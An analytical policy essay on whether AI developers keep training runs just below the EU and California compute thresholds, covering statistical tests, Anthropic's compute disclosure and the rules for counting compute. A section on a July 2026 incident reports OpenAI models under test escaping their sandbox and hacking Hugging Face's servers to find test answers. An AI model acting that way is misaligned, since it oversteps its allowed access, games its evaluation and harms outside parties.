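A law that takes effect at 10^25 FLOP gives developers no reason to stop at 3 × 10^25, about halfway between the two legal thresholds on a logarithmic scale. If runs also cluster just below 3 × 10^25, something other than the law is probably responsible. This test requires compute estimates that are equally accurate at every level, but no information about dates or customers.

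Only a few placebo thresholds can be tested, however. Suppose each test compares the number of training runs within a factor of 1.58 below a level with the number within the same factor above it. Only seven such comparisons fit between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP without overlapping. Even if the legal threshold had no effect, it would show the largest imbalance of the seven by chance one time in seven, or 14% of the time. For significance at the 5% level, it would have to show the largest imbalance among at least twenty.

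A placebo threshold should also resemble the real one in every respect except the law. Companies that like round numbers are less likely to aim for 3 × 10^25 than for 10^25. A level of 10^24 is just as round, but the largest runs passed it years earlier, when fewer companies trained large models. The most convincing test would use several levels and measure each one at the time when the largest runs exceeded it by the same factor.

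### Exposed and unexposed developers

Economists often compare people whom a law affects with people whom it doesn't, and a researcher could compare AI developers in the same way. Chip generations, prices and better algorithms should affect both groups, so a cluster that grows only among developers affected by the law would suggest that the law caused the growth. The researcher would need to know each model's training compute and where its developer offers it.

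Few developers are unaffected by the EU's AI Act, because they sell their models worldwide. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Developers normally train one model and sell it everywhere over the internet, because a separate, smaller version for Europe would need its own training run. Anyone in Europe can also download a model whose weights are public. The Act can therefore affect how large a model a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou trains, if the developer wants to sell in Europe.

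*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that models available only in places such as China fall outside the European and American rules. Their developers are the most obvious comparison group, but they are also the ones with too few chips. If the chip shortage kept their runs below 10^25 FLOP, the comparison would understate how much developers subject to the rules avoid the threshold, and could hide that avoidance entirely. Companies can also choose whether the rules apply to them. A company that trains a model above the threshold may keep it out of Europe because of the law, and the researcher would then count that company as not subject to the rules.

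Small samples are a further obstacle. Suppose exposed developers and other developers each have ten models before the law and ten after it. The share of models just below the threshold rises from 40% to 60% in the exposed group and from 40% to 50% in the other group. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between these increases, 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 31 points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would require almost 390 models per group in each period.

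A researcher could compare developers that would take on many new duties by crossing a threshold with those that would take on few, which would avoid the need for a group the law doesn't affect at all. If California's law influences the size of training runs, large developers that have never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP should stay below that threshold more often than start-ups or companies that have already crossed it, because a first crossing brings large developers the most new duties. The researcher would need each company's revenue and its history of large runs. But few large developers have never crossed the threshold, and those few may be new to AI and want smaller models anyway.

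### Different thresholds in different places

The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the American one is 10^26, so a developer that sells only in the United States has a reason to stop below 10^26 but not below 10^25. If runs clustered below each threshold, and each cluster included only developers covered by that law, chips or budgets would be hard to accept as the explanation. Comparing the two thresholds requires the same data as comparing exposed and unexposed developers. It also has the same main weakness, which is that almost every leading company sells in both markets, so the two thresholds apply to nearly the same companies.

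A change in a threshold would be more useful for telling whether the law caused a cluster. When Japan moved the weight steps in its fuel-economy standard, the clusters of cars moved with them, which no technical explanation could account for. If the European Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, or an American law lowered the US one to 10^25, as Anthropic has proposed, a cluster caused by the law should move to the new threshold, while one that came from 70-billion-parameter models would stay where it was. This test would need accurate figures from before and after the change, and developers might start to adjust as soon as they expected it, which would blur the comparison.

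### Models with disclosed compute

Using only models with published parameter and token counts removes most of the measurement error, but it makes the problem of popular sizes worse. Most such models have downloadable weights, as do the 70-billion-parameter models, so this sample is the most likely to contain a cluster just below 10^25 FLOP that is unrelated to the threshold.

Published details allow a more direct test, though, because developers often train models of different sizes on the same data. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for both the 8 billion and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3. The larger model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP because of its size, and there is no evidence that Meta cut its training short.

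A developer that did cut a run short to stay below a threshold would leave evidence in the model's token count. For example, a model with 120 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and stopping after 13.8 trillion tokens would bring that down to 9.9 × 10^24. If the smaller models in the same family had all been trained on 15 trillion tokens, the missing 1.2 trillion would be a reason to investigate. The researcher could use the smaller models as the comparison group instead of estimating a counterfactual distribution from dozens of unrelated runs.

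The test would miss a developer that chose 110 billion parameters from the start and used all 15 trillion tokens, which also comes to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers also sometimes give their largest model less data just to save money. A shortened run would be more suspicious if it ended within a few percent of the threshold, and even more so if the same developer had cut its next model to stay below the same threshold.

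## What developers disclose and regulators record

Only the developers know for certain how much compute their training runs used. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them "considerably less". According to IT之家, he acknowledged that the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since the leading companies usually keep these figures secret, but thought the subject had become too important for secrecy.

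### What Anthropic's statement covers

The statement gives no total for any model and doesn't list the ones below 10^26 FLOP. "Most" could mean six out of ten models or nine. It is also unclear which models count as released. For example, Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and infrastructure organisations, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in August.

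backslashN reports that a follow-up post on Twitter confirmed that Anthropic's compute totals include post-training, so the models aren't below the threshold just because Anthropic left out reinforcement learning. Other questions remain open, such as whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Vladimir Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5, a larger model. If so, the total for Opus 4.8 could be below 10^26 FLOP even if training the two models together took far more.

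Outsiders had expected higher figures. Before the statement, Nesov estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He later changed several assumptions, and the formula C ≈ 6ND gives the training compute they imply.

| Assumption about the Opus 4 models | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per such parameter | 120 | 60 |
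| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so the revised guess doesn't independently confirm it. But the size of the change shows how little outsiders know. If the Opus 4 models released in 2026 are among those below the threshold, a well-informed estimate was too high by at least a factor of three.

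Nesov's new estimate assumes half as many chips and 16-bit instead of 8-bit training, which together cut the estimated compute to a quarter. Even an outsider who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic used, and for how long, could be wrong by a factor of two without knowing the number format.

Estimates for the largest Claude models are higher. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from Anthropic's overall compute supply that Mythos used about 10^27 FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, notes that this roughly matches the long-term trend in training compute, but reports finding no reliable compute figures to check it against. Anthropic's statement is consistent with the estimate, since "most" allows for a few very large models.

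### Does the statement suggest avoidance?

Models far below the threshold don't look like avoidance, since a developer avoiding the law would train to just under the threshold. In the simple model, a developer that preferred a run of 10^26 FLOP but halved it would lose about $40 million in profit at late November 2026 prices, far more than the roughly $1.4 million that The Future Society estimates compliance would cost.

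If Mythos used more than 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic is already a frontier developer under California law and would gain little by keeping its other models small. McCandlish's explanation that algorithms have improved fits the totals, but outsiders cannot test it.

If many models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, others presumably used only somewhat less. Those others matter most for a bunching test, but the statement gives the least information about them. Three models at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would need an explanation, but one at 6 × 10^25 would not. Anthropic could show how close its models came to the threshold by publishing the total training compute for each.

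Anthropic also had an interest in making the claim. It favours a lower legal threshold, and the statement supports this by showing that a rule at 10^26 FLOP misses capable models. Saying that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors is also good advertising. But a lower threshold would regulate more of Anthropic's own models, and McCandlish's statement gave competitors useful information. The statement is probably true, but it is too vague to use as data.

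Independent evaluators may eventually be able to check such statements. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor measures including how Anthropic divides its compute among uses. These measures would not necessarily reveal the total compute used for a single model, and evaluators who learned it might not be free to publish it. Anthropic's policy proposals from June 2026 would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anyone who knows a run's cost can estimate its compute, so a ban on disclosing the cost would largely hide the compute too.

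No developer appears to have said publicly that it sized a training run to stay below a legal threshold. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because a company can always give a commercial reason for the size of a run. In Europe, admitting it could also draw the attention of the AI Office, which can impose the full duties on a model below 10^25 FLOP.

### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

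Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and, according to IT之家, described the bill's 10^26 FLOP threshold at the time as a starting point. On 10 June 2026, the company published broader proposals. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress to leave state laws in place unless lawmakers passed a "rigorous" federal law, with independent safety tests for the most powerful models.

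Anthropic (2026) published a framework for governments with proposed rules that would apply to developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic also says it may make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

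David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November. He argued that the rules would reach smaller and independent developers, while rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily and gain an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

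Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, but the June proposal exempts them. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and have no duties under the proposal, whereas the EU's rules would apply in full. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a bill without the financial tests, and Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft bill that he criticised.

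The comparison with 10^27 FLOP also looks weaker after McCandlish's statement. Some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier of capabilities, so at least one leading company builds leading models with less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold. Sacks could reply that this is only one company. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he has no access to their figures.

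The June proposal would probably cause little bunching just below 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $21 million at late November prices, roughly 2% of the research budget that would bring a company under the rules. A developer with that budget has little reason to stop there, and once it has trained one larger model, it is covered anyway. The research budget and revenue tests might cause more avoidance. A company with $480 million in AI revenue could delay a sale or classify some income differently, and this would not be visible in its compute figures.

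### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish's argument for a lower threshold relies partly on an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated their test environment from the internet. They guessed that the answers to the test might be stored at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers. The California State Assembly paper cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

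California's SB 53 did not require a report of the hack at Hugging Face. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributes this to the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold seems to concern harm rather than compute. According to the Assembly paper's summary, developers must report incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper mentions no such harm at Hugging Face.

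Both explanations could be right, but they imply different remedies. If the lack of serious harm was enough to exclude the incident, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not have made it reportable. If the models' compute also excluded it, then OpenAI trained them with no more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI publishes no such totals, and McCandlish's remark is too indirect to establish that the models' compute was within that amount.

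In November California proposed much broader rules in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report its Government Operations Agency prepared in consultation with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

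Wider incident reporting would address the Hugging Face case more directly than a lower compute threshold. Standards that apply to every company would also give developers no reason to stop a run at any particular size. If the legislature adopted them but kept the heavier duties above 10^26 FLOP, developers would still have some incentive to stay below that threshold.

Some researchers at the companies want limits based on something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Such limits would deliberately cause models to cluster just short of the permitted loss. Their compute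 totals could still differ widely, because a company with better methods reaches the same loss with less compute.

### Which operations count

A developer close to a threshold needs to know which operations count toward the total. In California, the total covers pretraining and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under recital 111 of the EU AI Act, it covers all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including generating synthetic data. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how to apply this.

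| Type of compute | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included if meant to improve capabilities |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Included |
| Training a larger model that teaches a smaller one | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the recital |
| Integer arithmetic | Included | The Act mentions only floating-point operations |

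Suppose a developer uses 70% of a threshold's compute for pretraining, 15% for post-training, 20% for generating synthetic data and 15% for training runs it abandons. It could then arrive at any of four totals for the same model.

| What the total includes | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 70% |
| Pretraining and post-training | 85% |
| The same plus synthetic data | 105% |
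| The same plus abandoned runs | 120% |

The synthetic data would put this model above the European threshold. The developer could argue that the model stays below the Californian one, because SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. Neither position requires a false statement or a smaller training run. A researcher would have to put official totals from the two places on the same basis before comparing them.

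Reinforcement learning leaves room for different totals too. The model first generates many attempts at a task, and the developer then trains it on some of them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it about 6. If a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token generates 10 trillion tokens and then trains on half of them, the two steps require:

2 × (10^11) × (10^13) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

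6 × (10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer that reported only the second step would leave out 40% of the compute used for reinforcement learning. The ordinary meaning of both laws seems to include both steps, since the model has to make attempts before it can learn from them.

Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue pretraining the same model after a first version is ready. If a developer releases a version after 6 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^25 before each of two later releases, the cumulative totals are 6, 9 and 12 × 10^25, which puts the third release above the American threshold of 10^26. A developer that counted each stage as a separate run would never reach the threshold, but SB 53 counts later training on an earlier model, which is meant to prevent this.

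The European Commission's guidelines set another threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve that model, more than the European threshold for a model trained from scratch, and would not normally take on a provider's duties. If modifications become that large, researchers should also look for bunching below one third.

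The guidelines also allow errors of up to 30% in a developer's estimate. A developer that underestimated a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP by 30% would record it as 9.8 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold. The tolerance is therefore about as wide as the range in which the simple model predicts avoidance. It doesn't entitle a developer to choose the lowest figure it can defend, but a regulator would find it difficult to tell whether a developer had done so.

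Rules for counting compute can also discourage safety work. Suppose a developer has used 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and is considering another 3 × 10^23 of fine-tuning to make the model refuse dangerous requests. If the fine-tuning counts, the model crosses the European threshold, so the developer has a reason to skip it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose seven principles for such rules, aiming to limit strategic behaviour, avoid discouraging work that reduces risk and keep the counting consistent between companies. The first two aims conflict here, because developers could use any exemption for safety work to hide other training.

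Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address the same problem for a possible limit on the compute companies use to make AI more capable. They expect companies to adjust or relabel their work to escape such a limit, so they would rather count some harmless activities than miss important ones. They note that counting all of a company's work would be simplest, but they prefer to leave room for safety research. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a company-wide limit, but an activity that adds 2% to the total for a model near a threshold can decide whether the law applies.

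### What European regulators can see

A developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission. The notifications therefore include none of the models just below the threshold, where there would be unusually many if developers were avoiding it.

Exact totals could reveal a shortfall of models just above the European threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 16 models between 1.0 and 1.57 times that threshold by the end of 2028. A count of nine or fewer would be significant at the 5% level. If developers stayed below the threshold as often as companies did at the American disclosure thresholds, the test would detect the shortfall between 20% and 75% of the time. The actual chance of detection is lower, because some of the 16 models predate the law and others won't be on sale in Europe. The researcher would also have to infer the expected number from the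 larger models.

A notification that a developer later withdrew would be more revealing. Developers must notify the Commission once they know that a model will reach the threshold, so the Commission might hear about a planned run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and then learn that the developer had stopped at 9.9 × 10^24. The original plan would show how large a run the developer wanted, so no one would have to estimate how training compute would be distributed without the threshold.

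The Commission can also learn about models below the threshold. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the computational resources used for training, for example as a number of floating-point operations. These duties start at about 10^23 FLOP, so they cover the whole range in which a researcher would look for bunching at 10^25.

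This documentation requirement has two important gaps. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers of models that were already on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and this covers nearly all the models near the threshold with public compute estimates.

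The first gap may matter less than it seems, because outsiders can already calculate the compute of many open models and the documentation duty covers the closed ones. The AI Office could combine the two sources into a nearly complete list of compute totals on both sides of the threshold, which no outside researcher has.

The Commission can request documents and further information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, but it must state a legal basis and a purpose, and the power exists to check compliance rather than to collect statistics. It must also protect trade secrets. The Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but the list could name the models without giving their compute. Economists who use tax records face similar restrictions and publish only counts for each income range. The AI Office could likewise publish the number of models in each range of compute, but with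 very few models in each range, readers might guess which companies made them.

### What American regulators can see

California collects much less. SB 53 doesn't list training compute among the contents of a transparency report, and developers below 10^26 FLOP don't have to report that they are below it. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies, and it holds the records that could show its decision was wrong.

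A published safety document reveals little about a model's size, because companies also issue system cards for smaller models. Under Anthropic's June proposal, a developer's safety framework would have to name the models it covers, so the public should be able to tell whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP. A bunching test would also need each model's distance from the threshold.

California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year, but SB 53 gives it no specific power to demand compute totals. It can ask developers for them, but those with something to hide can decline. The department must also consider evidence and comments from outside the government. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the legislature ordered the review partly because better algorithms could allow riskier models below 10^26 FLOP. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) states that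 models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

California still has to make choices about how to carry out SB 53, including which companies to cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author. The report describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The lack of compute figures is a weakness by that standard, because the state can't tell whether its threshold influences the training runs it is supposed to identify. A confidential yearly compute total from every large developer, including those below 10^26 FLOP, would take little work to provide because developers already track what their chips do.

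Cloud companies could provide a second set of figures. CSIS points out that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers, whereas SB 53 covers only developers. A provider's billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not how efficiently the chips ran or which work belonged to which model. The records could still reveal a large error. A developer that reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP of 16-bit training at 40% utilisation should have used about 63 million H100 chip-hours, so if it was billed for 120 million, it would need to explain the difference. There are no such records for companies that own their chips, which include some of the developers most likely to train near 10^26 FLOP.
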